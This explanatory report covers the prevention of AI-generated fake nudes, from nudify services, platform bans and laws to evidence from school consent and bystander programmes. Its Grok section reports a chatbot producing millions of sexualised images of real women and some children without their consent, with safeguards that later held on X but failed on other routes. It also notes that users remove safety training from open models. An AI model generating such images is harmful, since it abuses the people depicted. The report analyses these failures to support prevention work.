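Many people who make fake nudes upload a photograph to a "nudify" service instead of using a model directly. Ding and colleagues map the businesses and communities behind such images and sort them into 11 kinds of technology. Someone assembles a dataset and trains a model, and someone else builds an app or website around it. Hosting companies keep the service online. Search engines, advertisements, app stores and online forums bring in customers, and payment companies process the payments. The pictures then spread through social media, private messages or dedicated sites.

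A few companies dominate some of these links. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites in which Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62, and Google's sign-in service worked on 53. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines and payment companies to stop serving this trade. A few firms acting together could make it harder for most of the sellers to operate.

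When a platform acts alone, users tend to move elsewhere. Reddit closed a deepfake forum with more than 90,000 subscribers in 2018, and many of its members migrated to a dedicated site. A platform for sharing AI models banned models of real people in April 2025, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another platform. The dedicated deepfake site had over 650,000 users by May 2025, when it shut down because a company cut off a critical service that the site couldn't replace. Years of public criticism had not closed it. Nobody has traced where its users went, and Ding and colleagues list such ripple effects as a topic for future research.

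In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could digitally undress women in photographs or show them in minimal clothing. The apps had more than 705 million downloads in total, though many users may have downloaded them for other purposes. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage.

Under Minnesota's ban, passed in May, anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service must not let users nudify an image with it, or do so on a user's behalf. The wording avoids problems in two laws from 2025. Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make such material, which may leave out a general image generator. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider of a tool that someone has used this way if it lacked reasonable safeguards, so the law may not reach an app that nobody has used yet.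 However, Minnesota's law doesn't cover the underlying models. Britain's communications regulator has concentrated on how the images spread. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of intimate deepfakes on their platforms.

### Grok, January 2026

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers posts on his social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress them, and the resulting images appeared publicly under the original posts. According to AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed*, plain requests worked without any tricks.

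Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed 24 hours of the Grok account's output and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour, compared with an average of 79 for five leading deepfake websites (Fortune, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 9 January. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 images of children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

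That is more than 11,000 images an hour, well above Oh's figure, probably because the two counts covered different periods and used different definitions. The estimate for children is less certain. It is based on 101 images in the sample, according to The Decoder, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low. The total includes sexualised images of any kind, and doesn't show how many depicted a real person who had not agreed.

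Even so, the gap between 6,700 and 79 is some of the best evidence that opportunity matters. The specialised sites already existed, so anyone with a strong motive could have used them. It seems likely that many of Grok's users would never have sought them out. xAI in effect did the opposite of means restriction by putting the tool in front of millions of people at the moment they were looking at a photograph.

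X's first response, on 8 or 9 January depending on the account, was to limit the feature to paying subscribers, though free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok undressing real people, as Kapoor (2026) reports in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. Much of the decline on X had already happened by then. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in around half of the images it sampled at the turn of the year and in under 10% by 13–14 January. Some users may have lost interest, but without a comparison group it is unclear how many.

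Elsewhere the restrictions worked less well. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app was still undressing people. Desmarais (2026) describes a think tank's mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the Grok users' content depicted nudity or sexual activity, though some of that may have been lawful adult material. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, put Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million in its filing to go public.

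Outside pressure also continued. Ding and colleagues cite a report from April that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its app store, and in October Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation. Anyone judging a safeguard should test every route to the model, because this one would have looked successful from X's figures alone.

### How much displacement to expect

Suicide prevention has the longest record of measuring displacement, which here means people going elsewhere when one place is restricted. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides* (Too, Shin and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of barriers and similar measures at places where many people had died by suicide. Where restriction was the only measure, deaths at those places fell by 91%. Deaths at similar sites nearby showed no clear rise, with a ratio of deaths after to deaths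 before of 0.99 (margin of error 0.72 to 1.38). At other kinds of site, or sites whose type the studies did not specify, the ratio was 1.19 (0.90 to 1.58), so some displacement is possible. Deaths by the same method fell by 23% overall.

Total suicides did not measurably change, but this is a weak test because such sites account for only about 1% of suicides in Australia, the one country where researchers have counted. Poison restrictions raise the same question of whether people switch methods, on a larger scale. *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* cites a review of 62 evaluations in which the median fall in poisoning suicides was 1.18 per 100,000 people, while the median fall in all suicides was only 0.09. Overall rates move for many other reasons, so the difference doesn't prove that people switched methods, but it does explain why economists disagree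 about how many do. *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions* compares three evaluations, of which one assumed complete substitution, one a little and one none.

Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 reviews and rated 12 of them critically low in quality, but still concluded that several kinds of restriction work.

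AI safeguards may be less effective than restrictions on the means of suicide. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, as *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* explains, and a delay can save a life. A prank may be impulsive too, but a sexual interest in children or a fraudster's need for money will outlast a short delay. Sellers of nudify apps also actively look for customers, while nobody earns money by directing suicidal people from one bridge to another.

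Cyberattack-for-hire sites, known as booters, are a closer match. For a few dollars a month, they flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it fails. Their customers are mostly unskilled and often young. Police have repeatedly acted against the sites, and researchers at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and elsewhere have measured the results. The table combines figures from *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) and *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025).

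| Action | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police take down one large booter, April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 web domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
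| Police seize 49 domains, with arrests, December 2022 | Down 20–40% | About 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear change | None | Vu and colleagues |

Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the December 2022 figure as an upper limit. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues studied the 2018 seizures with different traffic data and also found only a temporary fall.

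Of the 48 booter sites targeted in December 2022, 25 returned, typically within a day, and all 11 targeted in May 2023 returned within a median of two days. The revived sites attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, but total attacks recovered, probably because new services appeared or customers found other methods. Traffic to the revived sites was therefore a misleading measure of success. An AI company's count of its own refusals can mislead in the same way, because it doesn't measure total misuse.

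Displacement was still far from complete. About half of the booters in the first wave never returned. Collier and colleagues cite a study of one large booter whose customers could no longer use PayPal, in which only 11% of those who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin. Most people evidently won't go to much trouble for a cheap, low-quality service. Acting through payment companies is therefore a promising way to limit nudify apps, although the booter probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

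One of the cheapest measures against booters, which are services that launch denial-of-service attacks for a fee, was to warn potential customers without restricting access. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police bought search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that such attacks were illegal. The number of attacks on British targets stopped growing, while the number on American targets kept rising. Growth resumed a couple of months after the advertisements ended, so they may need to run continuously.

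Displacement seems to be partial when the motive is weak and the next option takes effort, costs money or carries some risk of arrest. Restricting many suppliers at once also helps, since a single takedown did less than the closure of a shared marketplace. If a safeguard blocks 1,000 attempts to make an image and 30% of them succeed elsewhere, it prevents 700 images, which may well justify the safeguard, but if 95% succeed elsewhere, it prevents only 50. Nobody has measured that percentage for AI-made images.

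### Models anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what developers can do to prevent misuse. Developers can't monitor requests, ban accounts or withdraw copies that people already have. Users can remove the safety filters and undo much of the refusal training, and some offenders retrain these models on CSAM. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models adapted to produce it, now come from open models. Ding and colleagues cite a count of almost 35,000 adapted "deepfake" models on developer platforms, most of them sexual.

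The developer of an open model has to do most of its prevention before release. Filtering the training data matters more for an open model than for a hosted one, because no later safeguard will catch what the filter misses. Some researchers have also built models that stop working properly when someone retrains them for a forbidden task. Researchers have barely explored this approach for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), where the model would have to block training that combines children and sexual content while still allowing legitimate training on each separately. The usual methods also require examples of the forbidden task, so the legal limits on CSAM are an obstacle here too.

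Platforms that host AI models can refuse to carry the most harmful ones. At present they mostly react to complaints, and their lists of banned models generally block only exact copies. Checking models before anyone complains would help, but it would not affect copies already on people's computers.

Restrictions on apps and hosted services are still useful even though people can run open models at home. Running a model at home takes some skill and patience, and a boy who wants to humiliate a classmate this afternoon is unlikely to learn how. Nudify services matter because they use an open model and remove that effort for him. Laws, app stores and payment companies can make these services harder to use. Better filters at the big AI companies will not stop a committed offender who has a working model on his own computer.

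## Teaching people not to become perpetrators

Restricting an AI tool doesn't change the user's motive, so someone who still wants a fake nude can look for another app. A lesson that removed the motive would avoid this displacement. Lessons against AI misuse are new, but researchers have tested lessons against sexual violence since the mid-1980s, and those trials are the best available guide to how much teaching can achieve.

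### The theory behind the lessons

Course designers start from what they think offenders get wrong. A student may believe that a woman who doesn't fight back has consented, so the course explains what consent is and what the law requires. He may also believe that his friends would approve. Salazar, Vivolo-Kantor and colleagues (2014) write in *A Web-Based Sexual Violence Bystander Intervention for Male College Students* that perpetrators overestimate how much other men support what they do, so a course can correct them by reporting what other men think. Finally, he may not know how to talk about consent with a partner, so he needs practice.

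Their own course, RealConsent, does much of this through a serial drama. The characters ask for consent or fail to, and viewers see the consequences, on the theory that people learn by watching others. RealConsent also trains men to step in when a friend behaves badly.

All of this assumes that lessons change beliefs and that changed beliefs change behaviour. A questionnaire at the end of a class can test the first assumption, but testing the second takes months and depends on people admitting to sexual offences.

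### Courses for university students

Salazar and colleagues randomly assigned 743 men aged 18 to 24 at Georgia State University in Atlanta to either RealConsent, which has six 30-minute online modules, or an online health course of the same length. Six months after the course, the RealConsent men had 73% lower odds of reporting that they had sexually coerced someone (odds ratio 0.27, margin of error 0.11 to 0.70).

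That would be a remarkable result, but only 215 men, or 29%, answered the six-month survey, mainly because the trial ended early over funding. More of the health group was missing (75%) than of the RealConsent group (67%). The groups also differed before the course, when 37% of the health group and 27% of the RealConsent group said they had at some point coerced someone.

Salazar and colleagues adjusted for the earlier difference, and their conclusions held when they filled in the missing answers statistically. However, filling in answers this way assumes that the men who left behaved like similar men who stayed. A man who coerced someone after taking the course has a reason to skip the survey, and his earlier answers wouldn't reveal it.

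*Impacts of GlobalConsent, a Web-Based Social Norms Edutainment Program* (Yount, Cheong and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial of RealConsent, adapted for Vietnam with a new drama set among Vietnamese students. The trial enrolled 793 men who were starting at two universities in Hanoi, and more than 90% of them answered the survey a year later. The survey covered 45 specific kinds of behaviour, including photographing or filming someone undressed without their agreement, which was the closest any of these trials came to covering fake nudes.

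Yount and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.47 (0.31 to 0.72) for committing three or more acts. That figure comes from a statistical model that pools the surveys at six and twelve months. The separate figures are less encouraging:

| Men reporting three or more acts in the past six months | Before the course | Six months later | Twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalConsent | 21.0% | 13.6% | 24.7% |
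| Health course | 17.1% | 18.0% | 23.2% |

The ratio between the two groups' changes in odds since the start was about 0.56 at six months and 0.85 at twelve. At twelve months, the share of men reporting any act was practically the same in both groups, at 31.9% and 31.5%. The course seems to have worked for some months before its effect mostly wore off. Yount and colleagues suggest booster training.

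Shorter courses have done worse. *Self-Persuasion* (Wong, McDermott and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 241 male American students could persuade themselves of the importance of consent. In a 45-minute session, the students recorded a video telling incoming freshmen why consent matters and wrote about their own reasons for always seeking it. According to Hillert and colleagues, the men afterwards rated themselves less likely to commit sexual aggression, but six months later they reported as much of it as the comparison groups. They did step in more often when others misbehaved, so the session had some lasting effect.

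### Programmes for schools

Safe Dates is the best-known school programme. It consists of ten 45-minute lessons, a play that students perform and a poster contest. Starting in 1994, researchers tested it on eighth-graders (about 13 or 14 years old) in a rural North Carolina county. They randomly assigned whole schools and followed the pupils for four years.

One month after the lessons, Foshee, Bauman and colleagues (1998) found less abuse in the Safe Dates schools. *The Safe Dates Program* (2000) reported that the effect on behaviour had disappeared after a year, although the pupils' beliefs were still better. *Assessing the Long-Term Effects of the Safe Dates Program and a Booster* (2004) found that the effect had returned after four years, when pupils who had taken the lessons reported less physical and sexual violence towards dating partners than the control group did.

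It's unusual for an effect to vanish and return. One possible explanation is that pupils date more as they get older, so the lessons had more to prevent. Another is that the pupils in the analysis had changed. The four-year analysis covers only 460 of the original 957, partly because the researchers had to ask parents for permission again after the first year and about a third didn't give it. Boys were more likely than girls to drop out, which matters in a study of perpetration. The sexual-violence result is based on two questions about rare behaviour, and it only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04). A reanalysis, *Assessing the Effects of the Dating Violence Prevention Program "Safe Dates"* (2005), filled in the missing data statistically and found an effect on sexual perpetration at all four follow-ups, including the one where the earlier analysis had found none.

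Foshee and colleagues also tested a booster three years after the lessons. They mailed pupils an 11-page newsletter with worksheets, and a health educator then phoned them. It didn't help, and among pupils with a history of psychologically abusing partners, those who received it reported more of that abuse afterwards than those who had only had the lessons. The researchers advised against using the booster.

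In the one-month results, Safe Dates reduced the number of pupils with no previous involvement in dating violence who started psychological abuse. The reduction in sexual violence appeared among pupils who already had some history of dating violence. A universal lesson may therefore serve partly as secondary prevention.

Shifting Boundaries, a programme for middle schools, had a six-session curriculum and a separate set of changes to the school itself. Staff drew up agreements that worked like restraining orders between pupils, put up posters, and spent more time in places pupils had identified as trouble spots. *A systematic review of primary prevention strategies for sexual violence perpetration* (DeGue, Valle and colleagues, 2014) reports that the changes to the school reduced sexual harassment and sexual violence between peers, but the curriculum alone did not. The review describes a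 third programme, Coaching Boys Into Men, which tries to shape boys' ideas of masculinity and relationships, as promising but in need of more evaluation.

Teenagers' behaviour can also slip back quickly. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Preliminary Efficacy of Schools Championing Safe South Africa* (2025) evaluates a programme that tries to change teenage boys' view of what their peers accept. The share of boys in the programme who reported a completed act of sexual violence fell from 71% to 55% a month later. Among those still answering at six months, it was 68%, down from 72% at the start. The comparison group's share fell slightly more, from 61% to 55%.

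### Why changed minds may not change behaviour

DeGue and colleagues at the CDC reviewed 140 evaluations published between 1985 and 2012. Only 63 met their minimum standard for rigour, and only 17 of those measured sexually violent behaviour. Three approaches reduced it: Safe Dates, the school-wide part of Shifting Boundaries, and federal grants for police and courts under the Violence Against Women Act of 1994. Only Safe Dates works mainly by teaching people.

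Ten years later, Porat, Gantman and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Sexual Violence*, measured the gap by combining the results of studies up to 2018. Programmes improved beliefs, attitudes and knowledge by 0.37 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's scores vary), which is a moderate effect. The effect on all kinds of behaviour was 0.07, and the effect on perpetration was 0.03, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

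That average could hide a few programmes that changed attitudes enough to change behaviour, so Porat and colleagues looked at 62 studies that had measured both. The correlation between the change in attitudes and the change in behaviour was only 0.14, and not statistically significant. The programmes that changed attitudes most did not, by and large, change behaviour most, as they should have if better attitudes reliably led to better behaviour.

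Measurement could explain part of the gap. Many students who have just been told which beliefs are wrong will give the right answers without having changed their minds, so the attitude results are probably too high. The behaviour results may be too low. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Programs to Prevent Sexual Violence Show No Evidence of Curbing Assaults*, Porat and colleagues say that people differ in whether they label what happened to them as violence. A man who learns from a course that something he did was coercion may start reporting it, which would make the course look worse. Nobody knows how large these errors are, but they seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

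Elise Lopez and Mary Koss, who study sexual violence at the University of Arizona, accepted the finding in a published commentary. They want schools to teach practical skills for having consensual sex. Lopez told Social Science Space's *Sixth Edition of 'The Evidence'* (2024) that identifying a basic flaw gives the field a chance to build something new. Ana Gantman, a co-author of the review, still thinks perceptions are worth changing, but said "this just isn't the right lever to pull to reduce sexual violence rates".

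The evidence on adolescents is somewhat better. *Assessment of Psychosocial Programs to Prevent Sexual Violence During Adolescence* (2022) pooled 12 trials with 18,674 participants and found an odds ratio for perpetration of 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95). Multiplying the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π, or about 0.55, gives an effect of 0.10 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.17), which can be compared with Porat and colleagues' estimate. Their range is about −0.01 to 0.07, so the two ranges overlap, and both are compatible with a small benefit. *Sexual and Dating Violence Prevention Programs for Male Youth* (2023) describes a similar pattern in earlier reviews, which mostly found that programmes improve attitudes but differed on whether they reduce perpetration.

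A small benefit can still be worth paying for. If 100 pupils in every 1,000 would otherwise offend, an odds ratio of 0.83 reduces that to about 84. If only 20 would, the number falls to about 17. Teaching 1,000 pupils costs the same in both cases, so each offence prevented costs nearly five times as much when the behaviour is rarer.

### Single messages to the public

Public campaigns cost far less per person than courses, but a short message has even less chance to change anyone. In *Single-exposure messages for child sexual abuse prevention*, a study at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital, Westfal and von Heyden (2026) showed 2,019 adults in Spain and Portugal one of four messages. One gave facts about paedophilia and treatment. Two quoted a therapy client called Luis, who talked about either the relief of telling someone or his wish never to offend. The fourth, for comparison, was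 about diabetes. Each came with a video of under 20 seconds, and people spent an average of 56 seconds on the page.

The three prevention messages left people feeling slightly worse for a while. They had no measurable effect on stigma, which the researchers had worried they might increase, or on knowledge of treatment, openness to the subject or the intention to look for information. The same was true at a follow-up three to four weeks later, which provided usable answers from 55% of participants.

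The trial doesn't show how potential offenders would react, because Westfal and von Heyden excluded anyone who reported a sexual interest in children or had used CSAM. They were testing an indirect route, in which a less hostile public makes it easier for people at risk to ask for help. One minute was evidently too short to start that process.

Hillert and colleagues describe an experiment with 580 adolescents in which personal stories on TikTok improved knowledge of the consequences of sexual violence. Changing behavior is harder, but British advertisements against booters, the cyberattack-for-hire sites, were just as short and appear to have held back the growth in attacks, perhaps because they reached people while they were searching for the service.

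### Choosing the age, content and length

None of the 18 studies that Hillert and colleagues reviewed concerns AI-made images, and the trials of RealConsent, GlobalConsent and Safe Dates did not measure whether anyone had made one. Claims that deepfake lessons reduce the number of fake nudes are therefore extrapolations from trials of other behaviour.

The easiest choice is what age to teach. More than two-thirds of the evaluations in DeGue and colleagues' review concerned college students, many of whom had offended before they arrived. The trial protocol for GlobalConsent, *Preventing sexual violence in college men*, gives the median age at first perpetration as 16 to 17. Children probably start making fake nudes earlier, since they need only a phone and a classmate's photograph. Lessons at 13 or 14 therefore make more sense than lessons at 18. Teaching much younger pupils has a drawback,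 because a lesson about nudify apps also tells them that such apps exist.

It is harder to decide what to teach. DeGue and colleagues see virtually no theoretical reason to think that people commit rape because they don't know it is illegal, and they criticise programmes for spending time on rape law. Fake nudes may be an exception, because the laws are new, the picture is "not real", and Ó Ciardha and colleagues say that adolescents who make such images often don't grasp the consequences. A teacher can correct a boy who thinks he is playing a joke, but explaining the harm is pointless if he wants to humiliate a girl who turned him down, because he already knows it will hurt her.

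Lessons about peer attitudes should focus on disapproval, because telling a class how many teenagers know someone who has made a fake nude could make it seem normal. It is safer to survey the pupils anonymously, show them how many of their classmates would think less of someone who did it, and compare that number with what they had guessed. This works only if pupils disapprove more than their classmates think, so the survey has to come before the lesson plan.

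According to DeGue and colleagues, hostility towards women and rigid ideas about masculinity are more consistently linked with sexual violence than knowledge is. Yet programmes rarely address these attitudes directly, and the attitudes take longer to change than a mistaken belief about the law.

Three-quarters of the programmes in that review had a single session, and half of the studies involved an hour of teaching or less. Programmes with consistently positive results were two to three times as long as the others. Longer programmes may also differ in staff, money and commitment, so this doesn't prove that extra hours help, and Shifting Boundaries' six sessions had no measurable effect on their own. Still, a single assembly on deepfakes resembles the programmes with the worst record. A sensible starting point is between RealConsent's three hours and the seven and a half hours of lessons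 in Safe Dates.

The more important decision may be whether to spend the whole budget on lessons. In Shifting Boundaries, staff could stand in the corridors where trouble happened. Fake nudes spread through phones and group chats, so a school would need other measures that don't depend on anyone changing their mind, such as blocking nudify services on its network, publishing a clear rule about what happens to pupils who make such pictures, and naming an adult who will act the same day a pupil reports one.

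### An example for 14-year-olds

Suppose a school gives all its 14-year-olds six weekly lessons of 45 minutes. The first two cover how a fake nude harms the person in it, and the legal and school consequences. In the third, pupils compare their guesses about classmates' views with the survey results. In the fourth and fifth, they practise turning down a dare, deleting a picture a friend has sent, and apologising and getting help if they have already made a fake nude. The last covers the anger or embarrassment that can follow a rejection. In the same term, the school blocks nudify services and appoints a contact person.

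For the lessons to prevent anything, several things have to happen in order, and a school can check each of them:

| What has to happen | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|
| The pupils most likely to make a fake nude attend | Boys, or pupils with earlier disciplinary trouble, miss more lessons than others |
| They understand that a fake does real harm | Many still write afterwards that it doesn't matter because the picture isn't real |
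| They learn that their classmates disapprove | Their guesses about classmates' approval stay well above what classmates report |
| They can turn down a dare | Pupils laugh through the role play, or can't think of anything to say |
| Fewer of them make a fake nude | Six and twelve months later, as many admit to it as in similar schools without the lessons |

Lessons lose some of their effect at each step between attendance and behaviour. In an invented example, 40 pupils in 1,000 would otherwise make a fake nude within a year. Of these, 36 attend the lessons, 24 change their minds as a result, and a quarter of those 24 then behave differently, so the school prevents six cases. That is close to the seven cases that an odds ratio of 0.83 would prevent. Even if all 40 had attended and changed their minds, the lessons would have prevented only ten cases. Better attendance and better explanations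 can't make up for a weak link between belief and behaviour, and Porat and colleagues' results put that link in doubt.

The final survey should describe the act in plain words, such as "using an app to make someone you know look undressed", and avoid terms like "abuse". Otherwise pupils who took the lessons will recognise more of their own behaviour in the question than pupils who didn't. The answers must be anonymous, since the school is asking about a possible crime.

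Reports to the contact person are a poor measure of whether the lessons work. They may rise in the first months because victims have somewhere to go, and a head teacher who took that as failure could cancel a good programme. A rise in blocked visits to nudify sites in the weeks after the lessons would be more worrying, because it could mean the lessons had advertised the apps. If pupils know more and disapprove more but are as likely to make fakes as pupils in the comparison schools, the school should not simply add more lessons of the same kind. It could keep a short version and spend the rest of the money on the measures that don't rely on persuasion.

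## Training bystanders to step in

Bystander programmes train people who witness abuse, or its early signs, to step in. A boy who makes a fake nude despite six lessons will often show it to somebody, so these programmes can limit the harm without changing his mind. Their designers also hope that young men will listen more willingly to a course that asks for their help than to one that treats them as potential rapists.

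### Five steps from seeing to acting

In 1970 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published an explanation of why people in a group often fail to help. A witness has to notice what is happening, see it as a problem, take responsibility, know what to do, and then act. Suppose a very drunk girl at a party is going upstairs with a boy she has just met. Another student has to notice, realise that she is too drunk to consent to sex, and decide that stepping in is his responsibility as well as her friends'. He also needs something to say, such as an offer to walk her home, and the nerve to say it.

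A bystander who gets stuck at any step does nothing. The third step is especially hard in a crowd, because everyone can assume that someone else will act. Bystander courses try to help with each step, usually through examples and practice.

### What training changes

The most careful summary of the trials is *Effects of bystander programs on the prevention of sexual assault among adolescents* (Kettrey, Marx and Tanner-Smith, 2019), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews social programmes. It combined 27 studies, 21 of them randomised. All but two took place in the United States, and most involved college students. The review includes the RealConsent trial, which also measured bystander behaviour.

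The review covers all five steps. The effects below are in standard deviations, one to four months after training:

| Step | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| Notice | Little or no evidence of a change |
| See it as a problem | About 0.4 |
| Take responsibility | 0.32 |
| Know what to do | 0.63, from a single study |
| Act | 0.27 |

The last row matters most because it covers what students did. Kettrey and colleagues translate the result into about five extra acts of stepping in per month, though the questionnaires also count modest acts such as walking a drunk friend home. Students reported their own behaviour, and most of the randomised trials came from researchers who had designed the programme or worked closely with its designers.

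The effect then fades to 0.12 (margin of error −0.08 to 0.32) when measured between six months and a year after training. Kettrey and colleagues mistakenly call this a significant benefit in one sentence of their results; the margin includes zero, and their summary says the opposite. They suggest a booster session before the six-month mark, which is reasonable but untested, and the Safe Dates newsletter shows that a booster can backfire.

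Only six of the studies asked whether participants had committed sexual assault. Six months to a year after training, the effect was 0.10 in favour of the training, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.30. Kettrey and colleagues conclude that the programmes may suit potential bystanders but not potential perpetrators.

Longer training didn't obviously make students step in more. Bringing in the Bystander, a programme for college students, teaches that the whole community is responsible for preventing assault. Its designers randomly assigned students to no training, one 90-minute session or three. Kettrey and colleagues used the single-session results in their main analysis, then reran it with the three-session results. In the randomised trials, the average effect on beliefs about rape rose from 0.30 to 0.37, while the effect on stepping in fell from 0.23 to 0.20. Those averages include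 other programmes, so they are only indirect evidence about this one.

### Green Dot in Kentucky

The strongest evidence that bystander training reduces sexual violence comes from a programme called Green Dot. Coker, Bush and colleagues tested it in 26 Kentucky high schools (*RCT Testing Bystander Effectiveness to Reduce Violence*, 2017). They chose two similar schools in each of 13 regions and randomly gave one of them the programme.

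Educators from rape crisis centres gave 50-minute speeches to the whole school. They then offered about five hours of training to students whom others respected or copied, aiming to train 12–15% of the student body. The training covered three ways to step in: confronting the person directly, creating a distraction, or getting someone else to help. These students were meant to spread the new habits through their friendships.

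Students filled in anonymous questionnaires every spring from 2010, before the programme began, to 2014. The table gives the share who said they had committed sexual violence in the past year.

| Spring | Green Dot schools | Comparison schools | Ratio (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7.0% | 7.3% | 0.96 (0.85 to 1.09) |
| 2011 | 7.4% | 6.6% | 1.12 (0.96 to 1.30) |
| 2012 | 7.2% | 7.7% | 0.94 (0.81 to 1.10) |
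| 2013 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| 2014 | 5.0% | 6.3% | 0.79 (0.67 to 0.94) |

Nothing clearly improved in the first two years, but the rate of self-reported offending was 17% lower in the third year and 21% lower in the fourth. The share of students who said they had suffered sexual violence was also 12–13% lower in those two years. This is a useful check on the offending figures, because victims have less reason than offenders to give the answer a trainer would like.

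Coker and colleagues' main measure was the number of incidents. In 2013 the average Green Dot school had 161 incidents, 43% fewer than the 281 at the average comparison school. The share of students offending fell by much less, so most of that gap must come from offenders reporting fewer acts each. A few students who tick the "10 or more" box can change a school's total a lot, so the percentages in the table are more reliable.

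There are other reasons for caution. The reduction was statistically clear among girls but not among boys, and in the first year boys in Green Dot schools reported 22% more sexual violence than boys elsewhere. Survey completion fell from 92.6% to 76.6% over the trial, and students knew whether their school had the programme. Some benefits shrank in the final year, and Coker and colleagues say it was hard to keep delivery consistent across 13 schools.

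Bush, Coker and colleagues (2019), in *Do Violence Acceptance and Bystander Actions Explain the Effects of Green Dot*, investigated how the programme produced its effects. Its effect on sexual violence was no longer significant once they adjusted for changes in how far students accepted violence and how often they stepped in. This would happen if Green Dot worked as its designers intended, but all the measurements came from the same questionnaires, so the same pattern could appear if students had merely learned to give better answers.

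### Why the two findings differ

Kettrey and colleagues considered the Kentucky trial eligible but couldn't add it to their averages because it compared whole schools, and the students changed from year to year. Many who answered the later surveys had never had the training.

The trial and the review also measure different things. The six studies in the review that measured offending asked only whether the participants themselves had offended. If a trained student talks a friend out of an assault, only the friend's answers will show it, and the friend may not be in the trial or may be in the comparison group. Surveying a whole school captures it. *Bystander Intervention Efficacy to Reduce Teen Dating Violence Among High School Youth*, a reanalysis of the Kentucky data, says that bystander acts and violence would not be expected to be linked at the level of the individual.

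How long a study follows students also matters. The trials in the review did so for a year at most, and Green Dot showed no benefit after one year either. Coker and colleagues argue that new habits need time to spread from the trained students to the rest.

The results are similar in size. Green Dot's last two years convert to about 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, close to the review's 0.10. The Kentucky trial was large enough to distinguish an effect that small from zero, unlike the six studies in the review. It seems fair to expect bystanders to step in more often for a few months after a short course. Offending may perhaps fall modestly if a school keeps a programme going for several years, but a single assembly is unlikely to reduce it.

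### When the image is fake and the witnesses are online

None of these trials covered AI-made images. The five steps still apply to them, but they break in different places.

The Kentucky students shared corridors and parties, where a teacher or a stranger might notice something. Fakes often circulate in private chats that platforms can't access, sometimes for months, according to a study described by The Decoder. Only the members of those chats can notice them, and some images have no witnesses. In a survey covered by Education Week (2025), 27% of the young people who admitted making fake nudes said they had kept the images to themselves.

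Thorn (2025) found that young people overwhelmingly regard deepfake nudes as abuse that harms the person shown. For *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Among those who had seen AI-made sexual content, 23% agreed that it is less harmful than real pornography because "no one gets hurt". The question didn't mention a classmate, so the share who would excuse a fake of someone they know is probably smaller. A witness may also hold back until they find out whether a picture is real. A school can remove that reason to wait by treating real and fake pictures the same.

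Taking responsibility is harder online than at a party. In a chat with 30 members, nobody can see whether someone else has already told a teacher. The sender may take the group's silence for approval.

Green Dot's three options don't all work for AI-made images. Changing the subject can get a drunk girl away from a boy, but it leaves a picture in the chat. Telling the sender to delete it may work if he is a friend. Getting an adult to help is usually the best choice, but pupils have to know which adult. By the time most witnesses find out, the image already exists, and they can only stop it from spreading. A friend who hears the plan or sees the app open may be able to prevent the image from being made, so training should include that case.

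The last step is the weakest. When the teenagers in Common Sense Media's survey came across AI-made sexual content, 48% tried to forget about it, 42% blocked or unfollowed the sender and 30% reported it to the platform (they could choose several answers). Most of what they had seen showed strangers, celebrities or fictional characters, and only 24% had seen content showing themselves or someone they knew, so the figures don't measure how many would report a fake of a classmate. They do suggest that teenagers tend to move on. Boys in the focus groups called reporting slow and doubted that it works.

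Witnesses also have reasons to be afraid. A sexual fake of a minor is CSAM, so a pupil who reports one may be admitting to having it on their phone. In the same survey, 53% said they would be more likely to tell an adult if they knew they wouldn't be blamed. Only 13% of those who had seen such content would feel comfortable talking to a teacher or school counsellor about it. According to the study in The Decoder, tougher penalties could also discourage reports, since the culprit is often a friend.

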